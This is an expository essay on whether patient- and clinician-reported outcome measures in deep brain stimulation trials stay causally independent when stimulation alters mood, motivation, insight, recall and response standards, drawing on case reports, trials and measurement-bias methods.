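# Whether outcome measures stay independent when brain stimulation acts on the person reporting them

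## Brain stimulation, outcome measures and what independence means

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and a generator sends electrical pulses through them. Doctors use it mainly to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease and, far more rarely, psychiatric illness. They judge it by outcome measures, which are scores for symptoms or abilities, and many of those scores depend on what patients say about themselves. The pulses can also change a patient's mood, motivation and judgment, so a score may improve because the illness has changed or because stimulation has changed the person answering.

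Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist in Amsterdam and a pioneer of DBS in psychiatry, described a young woman his team had operated on for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an illness of intrusive thoughts and repeated rituals. Her compulsions did not lessen straight after the procedure, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy. She asked him to leave the settings alone because "I finally feel well!" Denys told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, and he switched the device off. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, took the story from a 2007 newspaper interview and treated it as a problem in medical ethics, but whether the woman's happiness should have counted is a separate question.

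The case is weak evidence because it involves one patient, recalled by her psychiatrist for a newspaper, and the passage Schermer quotes contains no rating-scale scores. Schermer also notes that the happiness could have been a symptom of mania, which is a known side effect of DBS in Parkinson's disease, or could have come from the lifting of a depression that accompanied the OCD. Still, the case shows the problem clearly. Denys could tell that the setting had failed because he was looking at the compulsions separately from the mood. If he had relied only on how she said she felt, it would have looked like the best setting they had found.

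### How DBS works and how clinicians choose the settings

A typical device delivers 130 to 180 pulses a second, each lasting between 30 and 200 millionths of a second, at a current of a few thousandths of an ampere. According to Neumann and Darmani (2026), in *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*, the pulses activate axons, the fibres that carry signals between nerve cells. The activity runs along those fibres in both directions and into their branches, so it reaches regions a long way from the electrode. (Early users of DBS thought of it as a local treatment that excited or inhibited one small nucleus. Few specialists would now describe it that way.)

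Most people who receive deep brain stimulation (DBS) have Parkinson's disease, essential tremor or dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions. In the United States, patients with severe OCD can receive DBS under a humanitarian exemption, which allows devices for small groups of patients without the usual proof of effectiveness. Researchers are still testing it for depression. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by participants in a yearly meeting of specialists that surgeons have implanted at least 300,000 devices for neurological and psychiatric conditions combined.

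After the operation, somebody has to decide which contacts on the electrode will carry current, and how much. In the usual open-loop arrangement, the device keeps fixed settings until a clinician changes them. In a psychiatric congress talk reported in MDedge's *What's next for deep brain stimulation in OCD*, Denys said that patients report their symptoms and the clinician adjusts the electrode to quell them. A closed-loop device adjusts itself in response to a recorded signal. Such devices are in clinical use for Parkinson's disease, where they track a rhythm in the subthalamic nucleus (STN), a small, deep brain structure where the electrode is also commonly placed.

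UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, has described one programming session for OCD. The clinician changed the voltage and asked the patient for ratings, and he rated his energy three, his anxiety nine and his mood four. Further changes had little effect until, at one of them, he smiled, laughed and said, "That feels good. I love it!" The patient's report guides the choice of settings, and the same kind of report later helps determine whether those settings worked. An automated controller that searched for the highest rating would rely on the patient's report in the same way.

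This matters mainly because the current can reach tissue involved in feeling and judging. The STN has motor, cognitive and emotional connections packed into a very small space. Clinicians who treat Parkinson's disease aim for its upper outer part, which belongs to the motor system, and as Neumann and Darmani explain, they adjust the settings to avoid spread into the neighbouring associative and limbic territories (limbic meaning, roughly, concerned with emotion and motivation). In OCD, the targets are the anterior limb of the internal capsule, the ventral striatum and the nucleus accumbens. All of them feed circuits for cognitive control and reward, so clinicians cannot steer the current away from those circuits, and an effect on mood is to be expected.

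Denys went further in his congress talk, saying that in his experience DBS for OCD mainly changes mood, which he described as "something outside of OCD". His patients all named greater self-confidence as its most profound effect, which the rating scales do not measure. AMJ's *Deep Brain Stimulation for OCD* summarises a study of ten patients, nine of whom reported better mood on the day of first programming or within the first several weeks. Eight noticed improvement in their OCD, which took three to six months. These are a small number of patients' own accounts, but they suggest that there is a period of months when mood has improved and compulsions mostly have not.

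Mood does not always improve, either. Fleeting and colleagues report preliminary results on electrode sites connected to a brain circuit associated with depression. Stimulation at these sites was associated with the onset of depression in patients who were not depressed beforehand, but with improvement in those who were severely depressed. If this holds up, researchers cannot correct for the effect of stimulation on mood by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because even the direction of the effect depends on the patient.

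Similar questions arise for methods that stimulate the brain from outside the skull, such as magnetic pulses, weak currents and focused ultrasound. Denys lists the first two alongside DBS in *Diepe hersenstimulatie bij psychiatrische stoornissen*, and Neumann and Darmani regard focused ultrasound as the closest non-invasive analogue of DBS.

### Four kinds of outcome assessment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts outcome assessments by where the information comes from, and FDA's *Clinical Outcome Assessments (COAs) in Medical Device Decision Making* applies the same four categories to devices:

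- A patient-reported outcome comes straight from the patient, with nobody else interpreting it. A pain scale is the standard example.
- A clinician-reported outcome is a trained professional's reading of signs or behaviour. The Hamilton scale (HDRS), a depression score that a clinician assigns after interviewing the patient, belongs here.
- An observer-reported outcome comes from someone who sees the patient in daily life, such as a wife who counts how often her husband checks the front door.
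- A performance outcome comes from a standardised task, such as a timed walk.

The categories differ in whose judgment enters the score, but they don't rank neatly from subjective to objective, because the patient can influence all of them. A clinician filling in a Hamilton scale gets much of the information by asking the patient. Observers are supposed to report what anyone could see, and the FDA discourages proxy reports, in which someone else answers on the patient's behalf, but a relative's impressions may still depend a good deal on what the patient says at home. A walking test doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but the patient has to try, and stimulation can alter willingness to try.

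### Independence as a causal condition

A more useful way to sort measures is by the routes through which stimulation can reach them. Call whatever the treatment is meant to change the target condition: tremor, say, or compulsions, or depression. An outcome measure is independent of stimulation if stimulation changes the score only by changing the target condition. As a diagram, that is a single chain:

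stimulation → target condition → score

Independence fails when there is a second chain beside it:

stimulation → reporter's judgment → score

The reporter is whoever supplies the judgment, who may be the patient, the clinician or a relative. When the second chain is present, the score can improve while the condition stays the same. It can also worsen while the condition improves, for instance if stimulation makes a patient gloomier about a tremor that has lessened.

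The diagram is a special case of one that epidemiologists already use. Hernán and Cole (2009), in *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias*, distinguish the true outcome *Y* from the recorded outcome *Y\**, and write *U* for everything other than *Y* that determines what gets recorded. The error is nondifferential if the treatment *A* does not affect *U*, and differential if it does, which the diagram shows as an arrow from *A* to *U*. When the error is differential, *A* and *Y\** can be associated even if the treatment has no effect on *Y*. Their example is a drug that physicians suspect of harming the liver. If physicians monitor patients on the drug more closely, they will record liver health differently for those patients than for others. The drug affects *U* through the physicians' suspicions, whereas brain stimulation can affect it through the brain tissue the patient uses to form an answer.

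Hernán and Cole use "independent" in a different sense from the causal one defined above. They call errors independent when the error in recording the treatment is statistically unrelated to the error in recording the outcome. If a stimulator's log were perfectly accurate but the stimulation badly skewed the patient's report, they would call the errors independent and differential, even though the report would not be independent in the causal sense.

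Randomised trials do not remove the second chain. Random allocation makes the stimulated and unstimulated groups alike at the start, which deals with confounding, where a common cause affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Bulbulia's *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* (2024) describes an experiment in which the treatment changes how participants present themselves when asked but not what they believe. The groups then differ only in their answers. The example has no common cause and so no confounding, and Bulbulia sees no easy solution. Investigators can correct the result if they know the size of the error. Otherwise they can design another experiment that is less exposed to it, or calculate how large the error would have to be to explain the result away. Blinding, which hides from patients and raters who is receiving stimulation, addresses what people expect but does not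 remove the electrical effect on judgment.

### Ordinary noise and differential measurement error

All scores contain error, and most of it is harmless to the comparison that a trial makes. If a score is the true condition plus an error, then across a randomised trial, on average,

apparent effect = true effect + (mean error with stimulation − mean error without it)

Ordinary noise makes individual scores too high or too low, but by the same amount on average in both groups, so the bracket is zero. When the bracket is not zero, the measurement error is differential. Suppose that compulsions stand at 30 on a 40-point scale in both groups, but stimulated patients rate themselves 5 points lower than they should because they are more cheerful. The trial will find a 5-point benefit even though stimulation has not reduced compulsions. Recruiting more patients will narrow the confidence interval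 around this estimate but will not remove the error.

Aaby and Siddique (2021), in *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet*, quantify the contrast between noisy and biased reports, using simulations based on a large trial of advice on diet and blood pressure. The trial had recorded what participants said they ate and, for 744 of them, the sodium in their urine, so the researchers could set realistic values for the error in self-report. Doubling the variance of the error at follow-up, without biasing the reports, raised the number of participants needed in each group from 117 to 193 but left the estimate of the effect unbiased. They then changed the slope that relates reported to true intake by 0.018 in the treated group alone, which made a true 22% reduction in sodium look like a reduction of 32.4%. This small change has a large effect because it multiplies the whole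 level of intake, about 8 on the simulation's logarithmic scale, and not just the difference between the groups.

The figures are specific to diet and should not be applied to DBS, but the asymmetry between the two kinds of error does apply, and it affects what researchers can gain by adding measures. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) proves that when error is purely random, an experiment can still estimate the average effect consistently, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, and that several measures give more precision than one. But any effect of stimulation on a patient's judgment influences every questionnaire that patient answers, so averaging three questionnaires reduces the random error without removing the bias they share.

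Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, distinguish additive differential error, in which treatment shifts the scores, from multiplicative differential error, in which treatment changes how closely the scores follow the truth. The error is additive if stimulation cheers a patient up and they rate every symptom a little lower. It would be multiplicative if a patient lost insight (awareness of their own symptoms and behaviour) and gave much the same answer on bad days as on good ones. Multiplicative error does not appear as an arrow in a causal diagram, so the two chains above are a simplification.

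Official guidance comes close to stating the idea of independence. FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), as quoted by Becaris Publishing, advises sponsors selecting outcome assessments to confirm that scores "are not overly influenced by processes/concepts" outside what they want to measure. That requirement applies to the questionnaire alone, whereas independence depends on both the questionnaire and the treatment. If cheerful people fill in a tremor questionnaire more favourably, it may still work well in a trial of a drug that doesn't affect mood, because cheerful people will be equally common in both groups. In a trial of STN stimulation, the same questionnaire will introduce differential error if the stimulation lifts mood.

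### When mood is part of the condition

Whether an outcome measure is independent depends on what counts as the target condition, which is not always clear in psychiatry. It is fairly clear in Parkinson's disease, where the treatment is for slowness, stiffness and tremor. If stimulation makes a man more cheerful and he therefore reports that he is moving better, his report is misleading. In depression, low mood is part of the illness, so stimulation that raises mood is acting on the target condition. A brighter report may be the intended result, and discounting it as contamination could discard the treatment effect.

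A depressed patient can report feeling better while the illness is unchanged. Depression lasts for weeks or months and affects sleep, energy and the ability to work, so an accurate report of a sudden lift in mood during a programming session can still be poor evidence about the illness. Stimulation might also alter the patient's insight or standard for a good day, and either change could improve a depression score without improving mood.

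OCD falls somewhere between. Denys suggested in his congress talk that DBS may relieve OCD by changing things psychiatrists consider separate from it, such as mood and self-confidence. If he is right, stimulation improves mood, and the better mood reduces compulsions. A compulsion score that improves this way is still independent, because it improves only because the compulsions do. The score is not independent if the better mood directly changes the patient's answers. The two possibilities can look identical in the first weeks, but they can be told apart by whether the compulsions later diminish. UCHealth reports that the patient in Colorado had unmarred hands a year and eight months after his session, which suggests that his compulsions did diminish. Nobody can say what would have happened to the young woman in Amsterdam at the setting she liked, because Denys turned it off.

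## How stimulation can change what a person reports

To answer a question about how far his compulsions interfered with his life last week, a man with OCD has to decide what the question means, remember the week, compare it with some idea of a good or bad week, weigh the better days against the worse ones and pick a number. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, used a similar list of steps to study how cancer patients arrive at their answers. Brain stimulation could change the answer at any of these steps. The evidence is strongest for mood, because doctors can change a setting and see what happens within minutes. It is weaker for memory and for the standards by which people judge themselves.

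### Mood

In *Mood Response to Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, researchers at Washington University in St Louis tested people with Parkinson's disease who had an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus on each side of the brain. They recruited 42 people but analysed only 24, mainly because many of the others' scans did not show precisely where the electrodes lay. Participants stopped their medication overnight, then completed four conditions in a single day: both stimulators off, only the left on, only the right on, and both on. The order varied, and the experiment was double-blind. At least 42 minutes after each change, participants marked how they felt at that moment on 100-millimetre lines between opposite words, such as sad and happy or calm and nervous.

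With both stimulators on, participants rated themselves happier, less anxious and less apathetic than with both off. The left stimulator alone had the same three effects. The right one alone increased happiness and reduced anxiety, but its effect on apathy was not statistically significant. The left stimulator raised happiness more than the right did.

The researchers argue that the higher mood ratings did not simply follow from the motor benefit, although suddenly being able to move could itself make people with Parkinson's disease happier. They give three reasons. Stimulation on the two sides gave similar motor benefit but raised happiness by different amounts. On the right, participants with higher electrode contacts reported a greater increase in happiness, although contact position made no difference to movement. And when only one stimulator was on, the participants whose movement improved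 most were not those whose mood improved most.

This is fairly good evidence that stimulation can act on mood directly, but it has weak points. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between movement and mood. When both stimulators were on, greater motor improvement did go with a greater fall in apathy (a correlation of 0.51). The finding about position is one of several correlations tested, and it only just reached significance. The blinding was probably imperfect too, since a person who has taken no medication can feel the stiffness return. The researchers caution that such brief ratings cannot show whether the changes in mood were large enough to matter clinically.

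Stimulation plainly changes what some people report. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease and no psychiatric history who became agitated and talkative fifteen minutes after a change to his stimulation settings. Two weeks after another doctor corrected the settings, the researchers filmed him while they altered the stimulation step by step. At each step he completed a mood questionnaire, on which a higher score means a worse mood, and rated his excitement from 0 to 10.

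| Setting | Mood score | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 51 | 2–3 |
| Right lower contact raised to 3.5 volts | 43 | 3–4 |
| Left lower contact added at 2.5 volts | −4 | 5 |
| Right lower contact reduced to 2.8 volts | −3 | 4 |
| Usual settings again | 46 | 3 |

When the team added the left contact, the man felt ecstatic, paced about, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. His mood score fell by 47 points in one step. His excitement rating rose by only a point or two, which seems very little given his behavior, so two self-ratings from the same few minutes differed on how much he had changed. He was too distressed for the team to test each side with the other switched off. They estimated that roughly 4 to 15% of patients have elevated mood after STN stimulation. Reactions this dramatic are therefore unusual, whereas more than half of the St Louis participants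 reported some improvement in mood.

Stimulation can also make people miserable. *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* (Simmons and Dashtipour, 2015) describes a 54-year-old man who began to cry during his first programming sessions and could not say why. Either of two contacts on his right electrode made him sad when it carried current by itself. When the doctors instead passed current between those two contacts, which confines it to a smaller area, he moved well and his mood stayed normal. His movement was good in both cases, so his tears are hard to explain as a reaction to it.

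Ten months later he agreed to let them bring the reaction back briefly. They gave him a short depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 39, three times. He scored 15 on his usual settings, 19 during the episode and 6 ten minutes after they restored those settings. Both he and the person asking the questions knew which settings were on.

His score rose by only four points, even though he was in tears. He was fidgety and easily distracted, and the examiner had to repeat several questions, so Simmons and Dashtipour suspect that he could not express how bad he felt. They also concede that the questionnaire, which doctors mainly use to detect major depression, may not suit a state that lasts minutes. His settings were the same the first and third times, yet he scored nine points lower the third time. The doctors think he was probably comparing himself with how he had felt a few minutes earlier,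 although they could not rule out a brief high after the low. If they are right, the episode changed his standard for feeling depressed, and that change lowered his score by more than the episode had raised it.

Small differences in where stimulation is delivered may be enough to change mood. In the pilot study *Mood changes with deep brain stimulation of STN and GPi*, Okun, Green and colleagues found that stimulating slightly above or below the best site for improving movement might cause more unwelcome mood changes in the subthalamic nucleus (STN) than in the globus pallidus interna (GPi). They describe these data as preliminary.

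In psychiatric patients the electrodes often lie in the reward system. In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues wrote about a 33-year-old man with OCD and severe generalised anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, a Nautilus extract from a popular book by the science writer Lone Frank, recounts what happened when the man came in for a new battery. Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him each time to rate his well-being, anxiety and inner tension from 1 to 10. At 1 volt his well-being was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his well-being reached 10, his anxiety disappeared and he said, "It's like being high on drugs." At 5 volts the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

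They settled on 3 volts, where he felt more or less normal on both counts. The next day he asked for a higher setting so that he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks, and Synofzik refused. The woman Denys treated in Amsterdam also wanted to keep a setting that made her happy, but her compulsions had not improved, whereas this man's stimulation had already worked rather well on his symptoms. None of the three ratings covered compulsions. The anxiety ratings are harder to dismiss because they concerned one of his illnesses, but they came from one session and could not show whether the relief would last.

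Immediate reactions to stimulation are common in OCD and often unpleasant. *A prospective international multi-center study on safety and efficacy* describes a trial in which doctors recorded short-lived effects at 34% of the visits where they adjusted settings. At the first such visit, the most common effect was increased anxiety, in 10 of 30 patients. Scores can also change without stimulation. In the same trial, average OCD severity fell from 34.9 to 30.0 on a 40-point scale between the assessment before surgery and the first programming visit, before anyone had received stimulation. Hope, the trial team's attention and the operation itself could all have contributed. The average was 20.0 after a year, so about a third of the total fall came before stimulation began.

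### Motivation and apathy

Apathy, a loss of motivation and interest, can bias a report in the opposite direction from euphoria, making it too negative. Someone who no longer cares much about seeing friends or going out may gain little from being able to walk better, and may have little good to say about the treatment even though it improved their walking.

For *Patients' expectations of deep brain stimulation, and subjective perceived outcome*, Maier, Lewis and colleagues (2013) interviewed 30 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery for deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus and three months afterwards. They counted what each person said for and against the treatment, and classed the outcome as negative if the complaints outnumbered the benefits by at least two to one. Fourteen patients had a positive outcome, eight a mixed one and eight a negative one. Motor scores on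 clinical examination improved significantly in all three groups, but the eight patients with a negative outcome were less likely than the others to mention that their movement had improved.

Those eight patients had been more apathetic and more depressed before surgery, and had more often expected the surgery to improve their mental state, which it usually does not do directly. A statistical model using only apathy and depression scores from before surgery correctly classified 27 of the 30 patients as negative or not negative. That figure overstates the model's accuracy because the researchers tested it on the same 30 patients they used to build it.

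A person's verdict on DBS covers far more than movement, and the eight may have summed up their lives accurately. Their quality of life had not improved, and their performance on a test of verbal fluency had worsened. But if their verdict had been used to measure movement, a motor success would have looked like a failure.

The apathy in that study preceded stimulation, so stimulation did not cause it. Apathy would bias the comparison in a trial only if treatment changed it, and there is evidence of change in both directions. In St Louis, apathy ratings fell within about an hour of switching both stimulators on. The later *Subjective perceived outcome of subthalamic deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Maier, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) followed 28 patients for a year, during which apathy worsened in the group as a whole. A quarter of the patients judged their outcome negative,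 and apathy before surgery again predicted which patients did.

The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Doctors usually reduce a patient's dopamine drugs once stimulation is working, as they did in Maier's patients, and a lower dose can affect mood by itself. Simmons and Dashtipour mention seven patients in an earlier study who became depressed some months after surgery, generally when their levodopa dose had gone down, and who usually recovered when doctors adjusted it. If something similar happens with apathy, the treatment as a whole could make patients' reports gloomier even while the current itself makes the patients more motivated. Researchers comparing surgery with medication in a trial could not separate the two effects using the reports alone.

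### Insight into one's own abilities

The man whom Coutinho and colleagues filmed had shown a different problem at an earlier clinic visit, before the other doctor corrected his settings. He flailed his arms, kicked out during a walking test and could not stop laughing, but he denied feeling euphoric and did not recognise how impulsive he was being. A questionnaire given then would have missed the reaction the doctors could see. Yet when Coutinho and colleagues filmed him in much the same state, his mood score changed greatly, and he had also said that at home he did things he both wanted and did not want to do. His insight seems to have come and gone, which would make it hard to correct his answers by a fixed amount.

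Patients can also misjudge what their bodies can do. Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (*I Miss Being Me*, 2017) interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease who had received DBS. One woman in her fifties felt fifteen years younger after the operation, tried to move a pool table and ruptured a disc in her back. She spent two months in a wheelchair. Another walked 10 kilometres to an appointment nine days after brain surgery. A third set off on foot to reach her husband after a doctor had turned up her stimulator, although he was days away. If these women had filled in a questionnaire about their physical abilities just beforehand, they would probably have given themselves excellent scores.

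Gilbert and colleagues suggest that DBS may relieve symptoms so well that people come to believe they can do far more than they can. If so, their reports exaggerate a real improvement. The score would still be independent in the strict sense, because stimulation would affect it only through the patient's movement, but it would be a poor measure of how much the patient had improved. The third woman's story fits this explanation less well. Her urge to walk came on the day of the adjustment, and she said, "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me." She knew that the stimulator was responsible and that a doctor could fix it, but this did not stop her.

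Patients told these memorable stories a year or more after their operations, and nobody had tested what they could lift or how far they could safely walk. The stories show that such misjudgments happen, but not how often. One of the women also said she had become so impulsive that her children no longer recognised her. People close to a patient may therefore see changes that a questionnaire about abilities does not cover.

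*Case Report of Dual-Site Neurostimulation and Chronic Recording of Cortico-Striatal Circuitry* describes a man with OCD whose doctors added stimulation on the surface of his brain to the deep stimulation he already had. During testing, he said it was as if the OCD were on the other side of a door and he could keep it there. Over the following period, his average severity score fell only from 25.1 to 24.3. He may well have had more control for an hour, but his sense of control during the test was a poor predictor of how he would fare in ordinary life.

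### Memory of the past weeks

The ratings in St Louis covered the present moment, which avoids problems of memory but reveals little about an illness that lasts for months. Questionnaires about the past week or month capture more of the illness but depend on recall. If a clinician changes the stimulation settings before giving such a questionnaire, the patient describes the days before the change while in a different mood.

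People often work out how they used to feel from how they feel now. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe a theory in which people assess their present state, consider whether they have probably changed, and infer their past state from the two. On this theory, a person who expected to improve but did not will conclude that they felt worse before. People who have brain surgery in the hope of relief have good reason to expect improvement, so the theory would predict that they remember their earlier state as worse than it was, which would make the treatment look more effective.

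Recall errors can also make a treatment look less effective. *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points* reports that people asked after an injury or illness how healthy they were before it tend to rate their earlier health too highly. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* also found recall problems in older hospital patients, and recommends that researchers take these into account whenever they ask such patients to look back. None of this work involved brain stimulators. The findings make recall errors likely in DBS patients too, but provide no estimate of how much a change of settings would add to them.

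### Response shift and the then-test

A patient with a steady mood and a perfect memory can still answer a question differently because it has come to mean something else to them. The educational researcher George Howard and his colleagues encountered this in the 1970s when they evaluated a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards, the participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than they had before, although they said in interviews that the programme had helped them. Howard suspected that it had changed the standard by which they judged themselves, and he called this change a response shift.

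Vanier and colleagues now define response shift as any change in scores that a change in the thing being measured does not fully explain. They describe three ways it can happen. The simplest is recalibration, where the scale comes to mean something different to the person using it. Suppose a man rates his back pain 5 out of 10, with 10 as the worst pain he can imagine. After he has a kidney stone, his back hurts as much as before, but he rates it 3. The man with the induced depression, who scored 15 before the episode and 6 after it, may have recalibrated in much the same way within half an hour.

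In reprioritisation, people change what they think matters. After a car crash that leaves lasting disability, friendships may count for more in someone's quality of life, and physical fitness for less. This mostly affects broad questions such as "How would you rate your quality of life?", where respondents decide how much each part of life counts, whereas in a questionnaire that adds up twenty specific symptoms, the scoring method already sets how much each one counts. In reconceptualisation, people change what they understand a concept to include, as when a person who has been through depression starts to think of exhaustion as part of mental health rather than purely physical.

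Stimulation could plausibly cause any of these, either directly or through the experience of getting better. In interviews reported in *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD*, one of 14 patients with accumbens electrodes said that as soon as the stimulator came on, they felt happier, less anxious and "somewhat more indifferent. (…) Like: What do I care?" A person who has stopped caring about contamination may give a lower rating for distress while washing just as often. Psychiatrists could reasonably call that a partial recovery, since distress is part of OCD, but the lower rating would not show that the person was washing less.

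Studies of depression suggest that response shift can make psychiatric treatment look less effective than it is. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* discusses a trial comparing antidepressants and psychotherapy in 155 patients. Recalibration made patients overstate their symptoms after treatment, which hid some of their improvement, and the effect was stronger after psychotherapy. Researchers found signs of the same effect in 1,025 depressed adults, but in 320 adolescents the error made improvement look larger than it was.

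A response shift does not necessarily distort a trial's results much, either. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* includes a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in people with diabetes. After treatment, low mood had become less important to what the depression questionnaire measured. This also happened to a lesser degree in the control group, and the shift made the therapy look only slightly better than it was. Changes that come with time or the natural course of an illness affect both groups and mostly cancel out. In a trial of brain stimulation, the concern is a shift that occurs only in the people receiving the current, and the psychotherapy trials do not show how large that would be.

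As a remedy, Howard proposed the then-test. After treatment, patients rate their current state and then re-rate their state before treatment as they now see it. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives an imaginary example. Bill rates his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 after it, an apparent improvement of 3 points. Looking back, he decides he should have rated his earlier pain 6. By the then-test, he has improved by only 1 point, and the other 2 come from recalibration.

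The then-test assumes that Bill uses the same standard for both of his later ratings and remembers his earlier pain accurately. Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues tested both assumptions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud while they answered seven questions before radiotherapy. At the end of treatment, about six weeks later, the patients thought aloud again as they answered the questions twice, once about their current state and once about their state before treatment. If the then-test worked as intended, patients should have reasoned more similarly in their two later answers than in their answers before and after treatment.

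Patients mostly did the opposite of what the method requires. The researchers counted 83 differences in the standard of comparison between the two later answers, against 70 between the answers before and after treatment. They found a similar pattern for what patients took the question to mean (103 against 94) and for how they chose a response (77 against 65). Patients behaved as the method requires only in the memories they drew on, with 101 differences against 118. One 78-year-old man simply repeated the 5 he had just given for his present health.

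The assumption about memory was no better supported. Only 60 of 162 answers referred to the same period and described it in the same way as the patient had before treatment. Some patients thought back to the time before they had cancer. Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues conclude that the then-test may replace one set of biases with another. The study was small and covered only one questionnaire, but it examined the assumptions directly, and its results cast doubt on the then-test, which needs both to hold.

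Brain stimulation complicates the then-test, in which people rate their present condition and re-rate their condition before treatment, because they make both ratings under stimulation. If the stimulation has made them more easily satisfied, they will apply that lower standard to the past as well as the present. The comparison may be fairer because both ratings use the same standard, but it still relies on the judgment that is in doubt. Asking the same questions with the stimulator off would at least let them answer without the current, though it brings problems of its own.

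### Separating severity from the way a person reports it

One line of algebra covers most of these routes:

R = λH + δ + error

Here R is the score a patient reports, H is the true severity of the condition, and λ (lambda) is how strongly the report follows severity. The constant δ (delta) is the amount a patient adds to or subtracts from every answer, and the error term is random noise. Cheerfulness can cause additive differential error, which is a change in δ, and a loss of insight can cause multiplicative error, which is a change in λ. Recalibration can change either. Reprioritisation fits the formula less well because it changes what goes into H.

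Take an invented example. Before treatment a patient's true severity is 30, λ is 1 and δ is 0, so apart from noise the patient reports 30. Stimulation reduces the severity to 24, but it also reduces λ to 0.8 and δ to −3. The new report is 0.8 × 24 − 3, which comes to 16.2. The score has fallen by 13.8 points, and the fall has three parts:

- 6 points are real, because severity fell from 30 to 24.
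- 4.8 points come from the changed use of the scale, because 24 now counts as 0.8 × 24, or 19.2.
- 3 points come from the constant shift.

The patient has improved by a fifth, but the questionnaire shows an improvement of almost half. The split between the first two parts depends on which of the patient's scales we use to value the real improvement. This split uses the old scale. On the new scale, the same improvement is worth only 4.8 points, and the change in the scale accounts for 6.

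A doctor who has only the reports sees 30 and then 16.2, and cannot work back to the true severity, because the report after treatment gives one equation with three unknowns (the severity, λ and δ). The same two numbers would appear if the severity had fallen to 16.2 and the patient's way of answering had not changed, or if the severity had stayed at 30 while λ fell to 0.64 and δ to −3. In the second case, the stimulation would have done nothing for the illness.

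Asking more questions helps only under certain conditions. The depression studies that detected recalibration used statistical models of how answers to different questions relate to one another and to the underlying illness. If patients improve on nine questions and stay the same on the tenth, researchers can suspect that the tenth has changed its meaning, if they assume that some of the others have not. But if stimulation makes a patient answer all ten more cheerfully, in the same pattern that recovery would produce, no question stands out, and researchers using the model will count the whole change as recovery.

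## Clinician ratings and what blinding can and cannot remove

When a patient's own answers are in doubt, someone else can do the scoring. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression* that the main outcome in most trials of DBS for depression is a clinician's score on either the Hamilton scale (HDRS) or the similar Montgomery–Åsberg scale (MADRS). They also warn that both scales contain partly self-reported components, which could bias the result.

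### What goes into a Hamilton score

The usual version of the Hamilton scale has 17 items and a maximum of 52 points, with higher scores for worse depression. The clinician gives each item from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 4 points. A rough sorting by where the clinician gets the information looks like this:

| What the clinician mainly relies on | Items | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's account | Guilt; suicidal thoughts; three items on sleep; work and activities; physical symptoms of anxiety; appetite and digestion; energy and aches; sexual interest; worry about health | 32 |
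| Observation during the interview | Slowness of thought, speech and movement; agitation | 8 |
| Both | Depressed mood; anxious mood; insight into being ill | 10 |
| The patient's account or a weighing scale | Weight loss | 2 |

More than 60% of the points depend mainly on what the patient says, and about 15% on observation alone. The boundaries are debatable, since a clinician may notice that a patient who claims to be eating well has grown thin. The MADRS depends even more on the patient's account. Of its ten items, each worth up to 6 points, only apparent sadness is rated mainly on how the patient looks and sounds.

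Stimulation can therefore change a clinician's rating by changing what the patient says about guilt, sleep and work, even if the clinician records the answers faithfully. Good interviewers reduce this problem by asking specific questions. A change in the patient's standards is less likely to affect the answer to "What time did you wake up?" than the answer to "How have you been sleeping?", although the patient still has to remember.

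Stimulation can change a clinician's rating of depression by changing the patient's demeanour. A patient who smiles, sits up and talks quickly will get fewer points for depressed mood and slowness, even if the change lasts only as long as the interview. In Parkinson's disease, slow movement can add points for slowness, so stimulation that improves movement could lower the depression score without any change in depression.

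A patient's demeanour can also raise the score. *No Consistent Antidepressant Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation of the Bed Nucleus* (Fitzgerald et al., 2024) reports on eight people treated for severe depression, several of whom had side effects from the stimulation, especially agitation. Adjusting the settings reversed these effects, but until then a clinician following the Hamilton scale would have counted the agitation as a symptom of depression.

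The insight item partly corrects for patients no longer recognising their illness, by adding up to 2 points if they deny being ill. But the same denial can lower their scores on questions worth 32 points, so losing insight will probably make them look better overall.

In *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, the neurosurgeon Cyron (2016) thinks that doctors may systematically underestimate how often hypomania, a milder form of mania, follows STN surgery for Parkinson's disease. Hypomania can improve scores on depression and quality-of-life questionnaires, although the current itself may be producing the happiness. The patient and the surgeon may both be content with the result while the family is dismayed by the patient's disinhibited and reckless behaviour.

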